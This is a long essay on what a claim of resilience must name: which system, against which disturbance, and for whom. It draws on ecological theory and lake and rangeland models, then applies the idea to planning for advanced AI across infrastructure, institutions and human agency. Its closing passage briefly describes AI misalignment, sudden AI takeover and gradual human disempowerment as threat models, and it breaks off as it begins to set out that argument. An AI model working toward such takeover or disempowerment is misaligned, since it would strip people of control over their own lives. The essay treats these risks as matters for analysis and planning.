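# Resilience of what, to what and for whom in planning for advanced AI

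## What a claim of resilience has to name

Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can take while keeping its function and structure. The technical term comes from ecology, where it describes how forests, lakes and fish stocks behave under stress. It has since spread to city planning, disaster policy and, more recently, proposals for preparing society for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Ecologists use it as a description, so a polluted lake can be as resilient as a clean one, but policy documents mostly treat resilience as a goal. The word alone doesn't define that goal in enough detail, and since about 2001 a growing number of researchers have argued that anyone who claims resilience should say which system they mean, which disturbance it has to withstand and who benefits.

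The sentence "society must become resilient to AI" leaves open what should be resilient, to what, and for whom. A government could fairly read it as calling for any of at least three plans, but could not carry out all three in full. The first would try to keep hospitals and power stations running when criminals attack them with AI tools, by confining the most capable models to a few vetted companies and letting automated defences take over from overnight staff. The second would guard public services against the failure of any one AI supplier by paying for many competing suppliers and for models that anyone may download, which would undo the confinement. The third would protect livelihoods by limiting how fast employers may replace staff with software, which would rule out replacing the overnight staff and take many customers from the competing suppliers.

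A criminal attack on a hospital is misuse, meaning harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. Limits on replacing staff address displacement, in which AI takes over people's work or decisions. A supplier's product may fail because of an ordinary technical fault or because of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. None of the three plans directly protects human agency, which is people's practical ability to understand, influence and reverse the decisions that govern their lives.

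### The parts of a claim

A small-town pharmacy illustrates the remaining terms. The system is the thing that someone claims will persist, together with its boundary. Here it includes the shop, its two pharmacists, its stock and its account with a wholesaler, but not the wholesaler. The system's function is to fill prescriptions on the day patients bring them in. The disturbance is the event or pressure that the pharmacy has to withstand, with a size and a duration, such as a three-day breakdown of the ordering computer.

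While the pharmacy's computer is down, the staff can phone in orders and write labels by hand for three days. After a week or two, regular customers begin moving their prescriptions to a chain in the next town, and once enough have left, the pharmacy can no longer pay its second pharmacist. Repairing the computer does not return the pharmacy to its earlier state. It has crossed a threshold, the point past which a system moves to a different state and does not return unaided. The beneficiaries are the people for whom the pharmacy keeps up its function, here mostly patients without a car. They do not include the owner, who pays for spare stock, or the health authority, which decides on opening hours.

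Two more terms describe why one pharmacy copes better than another. Resistance is how much outside force it takes to displace a system by a given amount. A shop with a paper order book has more resistance because the same breakdown delays fewer prescriptions. A slow variable is a gradually changing condition, here the number of regular customers, that sets how large a shock the system can absorb. If that number has slowly fallen for ten years, a three-day breakdown may do as much damage as a two-week breakdown once did.

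### Persistence and speed of return

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, gave "resilience" its ecological meaning. Ecologists had adopted from physics the habit of studying systems close to equilibrium and asking how much they fluctuate. That approach suits a device built for a narrow range of predictable conditions. Holling argued that when unexpected outside events keep disturbing a system, the better question is whether it persists at all. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used resilience to mean the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts.

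A system can be resilient without being stable. Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that has broken out six times in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s and is exceedingly rare in between. An outbreak needs mature stands of balsam fir and a run of unusually dry years. The budworm then kills most of the mature fir but spares much of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir grows back and eventually provides food for another outbreak. The budworm's numbers swing wildly, and these swings help the forest community persist. Holling also cited an analysis of thirty years of data on Canada's major forest insects, in which populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived extremes, while the steadier populations of mild regions coped less well with them.

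Steadiness can therefore mislead. Before 1930, fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large, sustained catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish until each population suddenly collapsed. The fleets then fished less, but none of the populations showed signs of recovery. This was less surprising for sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late. Such histories have no controls, and they are better evidence that thresholds exist than of where a threshold lies. Holling pictured this as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. A ball that starts low spirals down to the bottom, and one that starts too high runs out through the gap. Resilience then depends on the size of the safe region and the height of the gap's lowest point above the bottom of the bowl.

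The ecologist Stuart Pimm, writing in 1984 and again in 1991, used the same word for how fast a variable returns to equilibrium after something has displaced it. That is very nearly what Holling had called stability. The difference has practical consequences, and *Return times and resilience*, an appendix that Ludwig, Walker and Holling published in 1997, sets them out mathematically. Pimm's measure assumes that a displacement *x* shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

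d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

A displacement then falls to a fraction *f* of its starting value in time ln(1/*f*)/*k*. With *k* at 0.1 per day, it falls to a tenth in 23 days. The size of the shock does not appear in the formula, so a huge displacement takes as long to fall to a given fraction as a tiny one, and the system returns from every shock.

A threshold changes this. The simplest way to add one, at displacement *u*, is to write

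d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*(1 − *x*/*u*)

With the threshold at 100 and *k* unchanged, a displacement of 10 takes 24 days to shrink to a tenth of its size, a displacement of 90 takes 45 days, and one of 99 takes 68. A displacement of 101 never shrinks. Someone who had watched only the small shocks would have measured a quick recovery and learned almost nothing about how far away the threshold was. The appendix warns against assuming that a system that copes with small disturbances will also cope with large ones, since if that were guaranteed, "then precautions are never required." Slow recovery may be a bad sign under either definition, but for Pimm it reflects a weak pull near the equilibrium, and for Holling it can mean that the disturbance has carried the system close to its threshold.

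Holling later named the two meanings in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), calling the return to a previous state "engineering resilience" and persistence "ecological resilience". For planning, it is simpler to call the first "speed of recovery" and keep "resilience" for how much disturbance a system can take. A pharmacy that clears every small backlog within a day recovers fast, but it could still lose its second pharmacist after one bad fortnight.

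### From a checklist to "of what, to what"

Ecologists used many stability terms inconsistently, including "resilience". Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and judged the general term "stability" "so ambiguous as to be useless." They proposed replacing it with narrower properties: constancy for staying essentially unchanged, persistence for lasting through time, and resilience for returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance. Their "resilience" is thus closer to Pimm's than to Holling's, which is more like their "persistence".

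Their more durable contribution was a checklist of six things a statement about stability has to specify before anyone can assess it: the variable of interest, the level of description (one population, say, or a whole community), the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the temporal scale. Grimm and Wissel also warned that showing that one variable recovered from one disturbance does not show that "the system" is stable, though researchers are strongly tempted to write it up that way.

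Experimenters can specify each item on the list. In *Ecological Stability Properties of Microbial Communities Assessed by Flow Cytometry*, the system was a community of microbes in a reactor that ran for 435 hours, and the variable was the relative abundance of its populations. The researchers disturbed the community five times, with short pulses of changed temperature and acidity and, midway, by adding a more diverse community. They used the last sample before each disturbance as the reference state, and the measured variation between repeat samples to set how far the community could drift and still count as unchanged. Few claims about the resilience of a society include a comparable threshold.

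Carpenter, Walker and colleagues brought the demand to the joint study of people and nature in *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), subtitled "Resilience of What to What?" Practitioners had repeatedly asked them how to measure resilience in particular places, and they answered that anyone measuring it must first specify which configuration of the system and which disturbances they mean. They worked this out on lake districts in North America and rangelands in Australia. They kept Holling's definition and treated resistance as a separate, complementary property. They also pointed out that resilience can be undesirable, since polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient.

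Carpenter and colleagues also gave reasons for naming the period and the scale. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist for a time, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Once they had cleared too much, leaving fields fallow could no longer keep the soil fertile, so what made the society resilient in one period made it less resilient in the next. Resilience in one place can also reduce resilience at a larger scale. A region that gets through a drought on supplies from the state has persisted only with an outside subsidy, and if many regions depend on the state at once, the state itself may not be resilient.

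### For whom, and who decides

Asking "of what?" and "to what?" works well enough for a lake, but a region full of people with different interests raises a further problem. Lebel, Anderies and colleagues (2006) examined it in *Governance and the Capacity to Manage Resilience in Regional Social-Ecological Systems*, using case studies from around the world. A regional system yields many goods, each with its own users. Managing its resilience means strengthening some configurations and eroding others, and somebody has to choose which. Lebel and colleagues therefore added two questions, "for whom?" and "who decides?" On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, for example, the marine park authority raised the share of the park closed to fishing from under 5% to 33% in 2004 to make the reef more resilient. Some people benefited from that resilience, while commercial fishers lost income, for which the federal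 government compensated them.

Geographers made the same point about disasters and cities. Cretney (2014) traced how interest groups use the language of resilience for very different purposes. Cutter (2016), in *Resilience to What?*, observed that research and policy communities give the term different meanings, and that the meaning they choose shapes what they measure and do. In her 2024 Rachel Carson Lecture, she went further and said that putting the concept to use requires specifying "to what" and "for whom". David Maddox, introducing Bolter, Busatto and colleagues' roundtable *Taking “resilience” out of the realm of metaphor*, listed four questions for cities: to what, of what, for whom, and decided by whom.

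In *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, Brand and Jax (2007) conclude that vagueness has endangered both the clarity and the practical relevance of the concept, and that a precise descriptive meaning has to balance it. They grant that a loose term helps disciplines talk to one another and helps scientists talk to officials, who might never meet over a strict definition. Their conclusion seems right. The parties can start with a loose meaning, which may help bring them together, but they need a precise one to divide a budget.

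*Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (Meerow and Newell, 2016) sets out a planning process that follows roughly that sequence. The parties first agree on a broad definition of resilience and then work through five questions. "Who" covers who sets the goal, whose resilience comes first and who counts as part of the city. "What" covers the disturbances and the sectors, and whether the aim is resilience to a specific threat or a general capacity that would also help with unforeseen shocks. "When" separates sudden events from slow changes, and present residents from future ones. "Where" covers the boundary and whether protecting one district could weaken another. "Why" covers the motive, including whether it is desirable to return to how things were before the disturbance.

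Meerow and Newell tried the questions on two hypothetical plans for new green space in Los Angeles, using real data. One plan aimed to reduce flood losses and favoured neighbourhoods in flood zones. The other aimed at social justice and favoured neighbourhoods with the least parkland per resident. Both would count as making the city more resilient, yet census tracts, which hold about 4,000 people each, tended to be a low priority under one plan if they were a high priority under the other, and the correlation was statistically significant. When the tracts were combined into the much larger council districts, the conflict was no longer statistically significant, and neither were some of the places where a single project could have served both aims.

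### The complete claim

These requirements fit on a short form. The people filling it in answer two of the questions, who decides and why, by giving their names and reasons at the bottom. The pharmacy's entries here are invented.

| Entry | What to write | The pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| System and function | The thing that has to persist, its boundary, and what it has to keep doing | The shop, its two pharmacists, stock and wholesale account; same-day prescriptions |
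| Disturbance and size | The event or pressure, how severe and how long | Breakdown of the ordering computer, up to three days |
| Beneficiaries | The people for whom the system keeps its function | Patients in the town who have no car |
| Period | The span of time over which the claim holds | The next two years |
| Scale | The area or level at which to judge it, and whether outside help counts | The town alone, with no staff or stock on loan |
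| Loss that counts as failure | How much of the function may go, and for how long | More than one prescription in ten late by a day or longer |

The last entry is different from the threshold. The owner may reasonably call it a failure when one patient in ten waits an extra day, long before customers leave for good. Setting the last entry well short of the threshold is wise because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies.

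In the same form, and again with invented figures, the hospital plan from the beginning might read: "Over the next two years, the emergency departments of one region will keep admitting patients from the region's whole population, even if an AI-assisted attack disables their records for up to 72 hours, without sending patients to neighbouring regions. The plan has failed if any department closes its doors for more than four hours."

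## How the answer changes with the system and disturbance chosen

Since the late nineteenth century, shrubs have spread across large parts of the sheep country of western New South Wales, Australia. Whether the region has been resilient depends on what it was meant to sustain. Wool production has declined because shrubs crowd out the grass that sheep eat. Livestock farming as a whole has fared better because goats eat shrubs, and growing demand for goat meat in the 1990s made the once almost worthless animals more valuable than sheep. The soil has fared well because shrub cover protects it. Carpenter and colleagues compared this region with the farming lake districts around North America's Great Lakes. In both places, whether the region counts as resilient depends largely on the system and disturbance chosen.

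### Clear lakes and grassy pastures

A lake in farming country can settle into either of two states. In the clear state, the water holds little phosphorus, the nutrient that most affects algae growth there. Oxygen near the bottom lasts through the summer, and iron in the sediment binds the phosphorus that has sunk. In the turbid state, the water holds a lot of phosphorus and algae grow thickly. When they die and sink, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, the iron releases its phosphorus, and more algae grow. Each state tends to maintain itself, and a threshold separates them.

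The disturbance in this case is a short burst of phosphorus, for example from a storm that washes soil off the fields. The size of the burst that the clear lake can withstand depends on the phosphorus already stored in its sediment, which builds up slowly. If the sediment holds very little, the lake clears again after any burst, but if it holds a great deal, the lake has no clear state to return to. Between these extremes, the lake recovers only if the burst leaves it below the threshold.

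The amount of phosphorus in the surrounding soil changes even more slowly. As it builds up, it reduces the size of the burst that the clear lake can absorb. It also makes large bursts more likely, because storms wash more phosphorus off richer soil.

Managers of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin long tried to improve its water without changing how people managed the surrounding soil. The lake's water quality collapsed after the Second World War, when farming intensified and towns grew. By 1971 the authorities had diverted sewage away from the lake, but fertiliser, manure and spreading suburbs supplied phosphorus in its place. In the 1980s managers stocked the lake with predatory fish, hoping they would eat the small fish and so spare the tiny animals that graze on algae. This worked for a few years, until anglers caught too many of the predators. In 1993 heavy rain washed in the largest load of phosphorus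 ever measured there. Carpenter later concluded from research on the lake that this kind of pollution is irreversible without substantial changes in how people manage the soil (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*).

In the Australian rangelands, the pasture stays open largely because of fire. Dry grass carries a fire, the fire kills shrubs, and the grass regrows from its roots. Heavy grazing weakens the roots, so there is less grass to burn and more shrubs survive. Past a certain amount of shrub cover, too little grass grows to carry a fire even if the farmer removes every sheep, and the land stays woody until the shrubs grow old and die. Grass shoots change within a year and roots within two to five years, but shrubs take decades. Shrub cover is therefore the slow variable, and decades of grazing passed before it became a visible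 problem.

Side by side, the two cases look like this:

| | Lake district | Rangeland |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of what | The clear-water state | A mix of grass and shrubs |
| Resilience to what | A short burst of phosphorus, from weather or human activity | A short-term change in climate, grazing or fire |
| Measure in a model | Distance from the clear state to the threshold, in phosphorus per volume of water | Distance from the grassy state to the threshold, in mass of grass roots per area |
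| Physical measure in the field | Phosphorus in the soil, or livestock per area | Relative amount of shrubs |
| Social measure in the field | Whether market prices include the cost of phosphorus pollution | Whether leaseholders can earn money from clearing shrubs, or give enough weight to future income |

Hardly any lake or pasture has enough data to fit a model that can locate the threshold, so the last two rows list proxies that should rise or fall with the margin.

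The rangeland column would need new entries if the disturbance were different. Farmers there hold long leases from the state that allow grazing and little else. The state of the grass matters for resilience to drought or overgrazing, but resilience to a fall in the wool price depends on whether a farmer can switch to another source of income. The leases made switching hard by requiring separate permission for crops, timber and kangaroo meat. Relaxing them would have made the farm business more resilient to market shocks, but it might also have damaged the soil, which the restrictions had protected from ploughing.

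### A worked example

A simplified lake model puts numbers on the slow variable:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − 0.42*x* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

Here *x* is the phosphorus in the water and *a* is the steady inflow from the land. The term 0.42*x* is the phosphorus lost as water flows out and particles settle. The last term is the phosphorus the sediment releases, which is close to zero in clean water, rises steeply as the water gets dirtier and then levels off. Amounts are in arbitrary units and time is in years. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* uses a step-by-step form of the same equation, and Kwakkel (2017), in *optimization_lake_model_dps.py*, gives 0.42 as the loss rate of an "irreversible" lake. Carpenter and colleagues tracked phosphorus in the sediment separately. The simplified version represents richer soil only as a higher *a*.

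The lake is in equilibrium when the right-hand side equals zero. With no inflow, one equilibrium is *x* = 0, and the other two are the solutions of 0.42*x*² − *x* + 0.42 = 0. With an inflow of 0.03, the three equilibria are the solutions of 0.42*x*³ − 1.03*x*² + 0.42*x* − 0.03 = 0.

| | Inflow 0 | Inflow 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear state | 0 | 0.091 |
| Threshold | 0.545 | 0.400 |
| Turbid state | 1.836 | 1.961 |
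| Margin of the clear state | 0.545 | 0.309 |
| Margin of the turbid state | 1.29 | 1.56 |

Suppose a storm adds 0.35 to each lake while both are clear. The lake without inflow rises to 0.35, stays below its threshold and gradually clears. The lake with inflow rises to 0.441, which is past its threshold, and then drifts up to 1.961, more than twenty times its level before the storm.

The inflow also makes the turbid state harder to leave. A clean-up would have to remove 1.56 units at once, compared with 1.29 without inflow. Stopping the inflow would not clean the lake by itself, because the turbid state exists even at zero inflow. More active sediment has a similar effect to richer soil. If the sediment releases 10% more phosphorus at every level, the threshold of the lake without inflow falls from 0.545 to 0.464.

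The clear state has a second margin, because it disappears once the inflow reaches about 0.046, and the lake then turns turbid without any storm. A lake with an inflow of 0.03 can therefore withstand either a sudden pulse of 0.309 or a lasting rise in inflow of about 0.016. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) treats resilience to a sudden displacement and resilience to a lasting change in conditions as separate properties. Calling a lake "resilient to phosphorus" is ambiguous because it could refer to either one.

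Meyer also describes three outcomes after a lasting change has tipped a system. Undoing the change may be enough to restore the old state. Recovery may instead require cutting the inflow well below the level at which the lake tipped. Or the lake may not recover even if the inflow is cut to zero. In the simplified model, the first outcome occurs at loss rates above about 0.65, the second between 0.5 and 0.65, and the third below 0.5. Even in the third case, the lake may recover if someone dredges out the sediment, so whether a change is irreversible depends on which remedies are available.

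### How far real lakes fit the picture

Stored phosphorus can delay recovery. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, has documented this at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new treatment plant cut incoming phosphorus by 80% in 1973. Eight years later the bottom water still lacked oxygen because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Soils can store just as much. *Phosphorus lability across diverse agricultural contexts with legacy sources* covers more than 600 soils and sediments from seven American watersheds. At every site, the top centimetre of soil held enough phosphorus to keep losses high for decades.

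However, the slow variable is not always the cause. *Legacy P and water quality perspective* (Stackpoole, 2026) describes watersheds where farmers' yearly phosphorus surplus shrank but the rivers carried no less phosphorus. Old phosphorus was probably not a significant source there. Stackpoole hypothesizes that management had changed, for example that someone had removed the strips of vegetation that used to keep phosphorus out of the river.

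It is also in doubt whether shallow lakes have two alternative states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States with simulations of lakes with and without two such states. If the real lakes had two states, averaging over more years should have split the measurements into a clear group and a turbid group, but no such split appeared. In five-year averages, nutrients in the water explained more than 80% of the variation in the pigment used to measure algae.

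This is strong evidence against the idea that a shallow lake can be either clear or turbid at the same nutrient level. It bears less directly on the lake model, in which the two states are two levels of phosphorus in the water at the same inflow, because algae could follow phosphorus closely in either state. The lakes in the study also had mean depths of at most 3 metres, and Lake Mendota is much deeper. Still, shallow lakes were the standard example of an ecosystem with two states, and Davidson and colleagues cite a review in which very few of 135 reported freshwater shifts of this kind met strict criteria. Anyone who claims a margin for another system should first show that it has a threshold. If it has none, the useful questions are how far its performance falls under a given pressure and how quickly it recovers.

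### One shock or a series

The margin in the table applies to a single shock that hits the lake at rest. A second pulse of 0.35 tips even the lake without inflow if it arrives within about three and a half years of the first, because the water still holds more than 0.195 units by then. Meyer points out that recovery speed also matters for persistence when shocks come in a series. A system that recovers quickly between shocks is harder to push past its threshold, even if the threshold is no further away. The pull back toward the resting point has to be strong somewhere on the way to the threshold, but not necessarily near the resting point, where people usually measure it.

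Arani, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience* (2021), argue that isolated shocks are an artificial idea, since most systems face constant small ones. They propose measuring the expected time before a run of shocks carries a system over the threshold, much like a life expectancy. They estimated this for blue-green algae in a lake and for the switches between cold and milder periods in the glacial climate. The method needs long, detailed records of both states, and a society that has never crossed the threshold has no record of the state beyond it. *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations* (2026) adapts the method to shorter records, but the estimate remains sensitive to where the tipping point lies.

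### Resistance

Carpenter and colleagues measure resilience by how far the state of the system can move. For a lake, the unit is phosphorus per volume of water, whereas the phosphorus a storm delivers is measured in tonnes. Resistance, the force needed to move the system by a given amount, connects the two. A system with more resilience but less resistance can therefore give way before a less resilient one.

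In an invented example, a small lake stays clear until its phosphorus level rises by 0.545, and a large lake with twice as much water stays clear until its level rises by 0.309. Measured by this margin, the small lake is more resilient. But a tonne of phosphorus raises the level by 0.2 in the small lake and by 0.1 in the large one, so the small lake tips after 2.7 tonnes and the large lake after 3.1. A storm that brings 3 tonnes therefore turns the small lake turbid and leaves the large one clear.

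The lakes' ranking depends on the unit used to measure the disturbance. Tonnes matter more for planning because storms wash phosphorus into the lakes by the tonne. But a lake's margin and its response to a given storm call for different remedies. Reducing the phosphorus in soil and sediment widens the margin, while a barrier that keeps out some of the runoff reduces how far the storm moves the lake.

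Some ecologists have instead used "resistance" to mean the steepness of the slope that pulls a system back after a shock. Meyer warns against equating this with withstanding the shock, noting that in a forest fire, the factors that keep plants from burning can be quite different from those that help them grow back over the following years.

### Margin and lost service

Measuring speed of recovery can also reverse a ranking. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) gives the usual measure, which is the time it takes for a small displacement to shrink by about 63%. For the lake without inflow, this is 2.4 years in the clear state and 4.4 years in the turbid state. The clear state recovers faster, although the turbid state has more than twice the margin.

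Engineers often want to know how much service people lose along the way. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2003, in a framework for communities facing earthquakes. If *Q*(*t*) is the quality of a service at time *t*, as a percentage of normal, the loss is

*L* = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

from the moment of the shock until full recovery. A service that drops to half for ten days loses as much as one that stops altogether for five. The measure combines the depth of the drop with its length, and a smaller figure is better.

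Two hospitals, with invented figures, show how this can differ from the margin. Let *x* be the percentage of appointments lost after a computer failure. North Hospital has many staff who can work on paper but repairs its systems slowly. South Hospital repairs its systems fast but relies on them so heavily that once it loses more than 40% of its appointments, backlogs drive staff away and the losses grow. Both follow the previous section's threshold equation, d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*(1 − *x*/*u*), in which a shock of size *s* causes a total loss of (*u*/*k*) ln(1/(1 − *s*/*u*)).

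| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold *u* | 80% | 40% |
| Recovery rate *k* | 0.05 per day | 0.5 per day |
| Loss after a 30% shock | 7.5 full days of service | 1.1 full days |
| Loss after a 50% shock | 15.7 full days | No recovery |

North has twice South's margin, yet it loses almost seven times as much service as South after a shock of 30%. After a shock of 50%, South loses all its appointments within three days, and its total loss overtakes North's in under seventeen days. South's design is better for almost any shock below 40% and worse for larger ones.

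### Period and scale

A lake that eventually recovers may do so too late for the people who use it now. Meyer cites work by Rougé and colleagues in which resilience depends on the planning horizon, so a system can be resilient over fifty years but not over twenty. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) quantifies this as the smallest shock from which a system will not recover within a set number of years.

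Suppose that "return" for the lake without inflow means getting back below 0.1. The lake can absorb a pulse of just under 0.545 with no time limit, but only about 0.46 if it has to return within ten years and about 0.31 if it has to return within five. It takes nearly six years to return after the storm that added 0.35. A town that could go without clean water for at most five years would have to count that storm as a failure, although the lake never came near its threshold.

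The margin may also shrink over the period. A pulse of 0.35 is survivable only while the inflow stays below about 0.026. If the inflow starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.001 a year, a pulse of that size stops being survivable after roughly six years. The phosphorus in the water rises only from about 0.055 to 0.074 in that time, so someone who monitors the water but not the soil would see little cause for concern.

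Iron axes similarly made early farming societies more resilient in one period at the expense of their resilience in the next. The people making such a tradeoff may not notice it, because their own generation does become more resilient. A claim that covers only the years of gain can be true even if that gain leaves later generations less resilient.

A region can also look resilient because it draws on resources from elsewhere. Australia's wool country looked durable for a long time, but the industry began with imported money and technology and later received public help during droughts. A national scheme funded by the producers also supported wool prices. Carpenter and colleagues judge that a lasting wool industry could never have begun without such support from other scales. They expect that tourism and conservation would also need public investment to replace wool, but warn that too much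 investment would tie people to another industry whose customers may disappear.

A region that can call on outside help is safer in a local drought, but it is a mistake to count the same help many times. If a state with ten regions keeps enough feed in reserve for two, each region could get through a drought of its own, but the reserve would not cover a drought in all ten at once.

Isolation can remove the subsidy from elsewhere and so test a system's resilience at a single scale. When the slave trade cut off the people of Ukara Island in East Africa from their neighbours, they developed a labour-intensive way of farming that fed the island without outside supplies. This way of farming lasted until the slave trade ended.

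## What is to be protected: infrastructure, institutions or human agency

The phrase "AI resilience" is ambiguous. People use it for AI systems that keep working, for a society that withstands AI's effects, and for AI that protects something else.

### Three meanings of "AI resilience"

The security group NHIMG uses "resilience" to describe AI systems that stay protected, recoverable and governable when disrupted. The OpenAI Foundation means something much broader by "societal resilience in the age of AI", to which it has committed $25 billion. *Operational resilience in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), from ISACA, an association of technology auditors, is about using AI to help organisations anticipate and adapt to disruption. Some people combine meanings. Ammann, who works at a British government research agency, asks in one talk both how civilisation can withstand the spread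 of machine intelligence and which AI-enabled defences to speed up.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients doctors see first. The hospital could call itself AI-resilient because the software stays online during a cyberattack, because patients still get good care when the software ranks them badly, or because a separate AI program spots the attack early. These kinds of resilience can conflict, since software that nobody can knock offline may also be hard for doctors to switch off.

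*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) gathers the views of more than 50 experts for the technology magazine IT Pro. They did not entirely agree on what the term means, and most defined it from within their own discipline. For a backup team, it means restoring a system after an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) has corrupted or deleted something. For a security team, it means treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and for a governance team, it means having proof for regulators. None of these definitions includes protecting people outside the company. Because the views were collected for a feature article, they are good evidence that the term has several meanings but do not show how common each one is.

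In plans to prepare society for advanced AI, "resilience" needs to mean society's ability to withstand AI's effects, but "society" is too broad to identify what is to be protected. The main candidates are infrastructure, institutions and human agency. The entries below are invented examples of how a claim might describe each.

| | Infrastructure | Institution | Human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A city's water supply | A benefits agency | Residents' power over decisions about their benefits |
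| Boundary | Reservoirs, pumps, control software and operators | The agency's staff, rules and software, and the tribunal that hears appeals | Everyone who claims or may need to claim, and every decision that affects their payments |
| Function to keep | Safe water at every tap | The right payment to every eligible person, on time | People can learn the reasons for a decision, influence the rules and get mistakes undone |
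| Failure | Homes without water for more than 12 hours | Eligible people go unpaid while the agency stays open | People can still appeal and vote, but doing so almost never changes anything |
| Possible measures | Household-hours without water; days the operators can run the pumps by hand | Share of eligible people paid correctly and on time | Share of mistakes corrected; time that takes; time needed to return to the old system |

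### Infrastructure

American policy defines critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. OpenMined's *moving fast doesnt have to break things* gives the definition from a presidential directive, which covers the systems, networks and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly affect national security, the economy, public health or safety. Private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also listed 55 critical functions, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* takes as a starting point. Functions are a better basis for a resilience claim than assets, because a water company can lose a pumping station and still supply every home.

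AI makes the boundary harder to draw. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Operators increasingly need AI to manage the power grid, transport and communications networks, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. The authors compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They consider the stakes higher now. An AI failure at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, but one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

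A small calculation with invented figures shows why the two-way dependence matters. Suppose a storm directly cuts a region's power supply by 10%. Each 1% of lost power takes away 0.5% of the region's AI service, and each 1% of lost AI service costs another 0.4% of the power because operators run the grid less well. If *a* and *b* are these two rates, the total loss of power is

*P* = 10% / (1 − *ab*)

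which comes to 12.5%. If both dependences deepen, to 0.9 and 0.8, the same storm costs the region 36% of its power. Once *ab* reaches 1, the losses feed each other until something outside the formula stops them. Keeping enough staff to run the grid by hand could cut *b* to 0.1, and the loss would then be 11% even if AI depended on power as heavily as before.

Anyone making a resilience claim therefore has to decide whether AI itself belongs inside the protected system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this would give the industry access to federal services and tools. The proposed sector includes the most advanced models, data centres and specialised hardware, according to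 SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that an attack on any part of it could spread to many industries.

In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky likewise wants to map, harden and stress-test the systems that make AI possible. That makes sense for a city whose water supply already depends on AI. But the city would be more resilient if its water could flow without AI, and money spent on protecting data centres does little to make that possible.

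The stronger claim also covers the situations in which AI is likely to perform worst. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI can handle statistically predictable uncertainty but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. They propose limiting AI's autonomy and choosing among four modes of human oversight, depending on the task's complexity, risk and the severity of its potential consequences. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition asks the government to enable more AI-based defences for industrial control systems. The proposals are compatible if operators can still run the plant when both the controls and the defences fail.

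### Institutions

An institution can survive without serving its purpose. A benefits agency survives as long as it has a budget, an office and legal powers, but its purpose is to get the right money to eligible people on time. It could keep its budget and answer every claim within a day while wrongly refusing thousands of people. Conversely, if a government closed the agency and had the tax office make the same payments just as reliably, claimants would lose nothing.

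A court can fail even while its annual report looks excellent. Suppose the judges of an overloaded court let software draft every judgment and spend a minute on each before signing. The court closes more cases than ever and costs less, but if nobody has weighed the evidence, the people in those cases have not had a hearing.

Measures of activity miss this kind of failure. PwC, which advises companies on AI resilience, warns in *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* that AI failures often do not look like outages and may instead appear as silent drift or poorer decisions. To know whether it still serves its purpose, an agency has to check its decisions against something other than its own records. It could pick 500 refusals at random and have independent caseworkers decide them again without seeing the first result. If they found 30 wrong refusals, the true error rate among all refusals would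 probably lie between 4% and 8%. The agency would also need to look for eligible people who never applied, because a sample of refusals would not include them.

A claim about an institution's resilience should name the institution's purpose and treat the organisation as a means to it. There are also reasons to keep the organisation, since staff who know the work are hard to replace and a new body may take years to earn trust. But these reasons concern how best to serve the purpose, and they may not hold in a given case.

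### Human agency

An institution that pays everyone correctly may still leave people with no say over its rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous, prosperous and still hold formal authority, but have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction. As shorthand, it rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some influence or one where half the people have all of it. The loss becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence, which fits the idea of a threshold.

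People can keep their agency without making every decision themselves. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps their agency, provided the patient can ask why, refuse, and find another surgeon. The same applies to someone who lets AI handle a tax return.

#### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument that people could lose agency without any attack, breakdown or sudden AI takeover. It has six steps:

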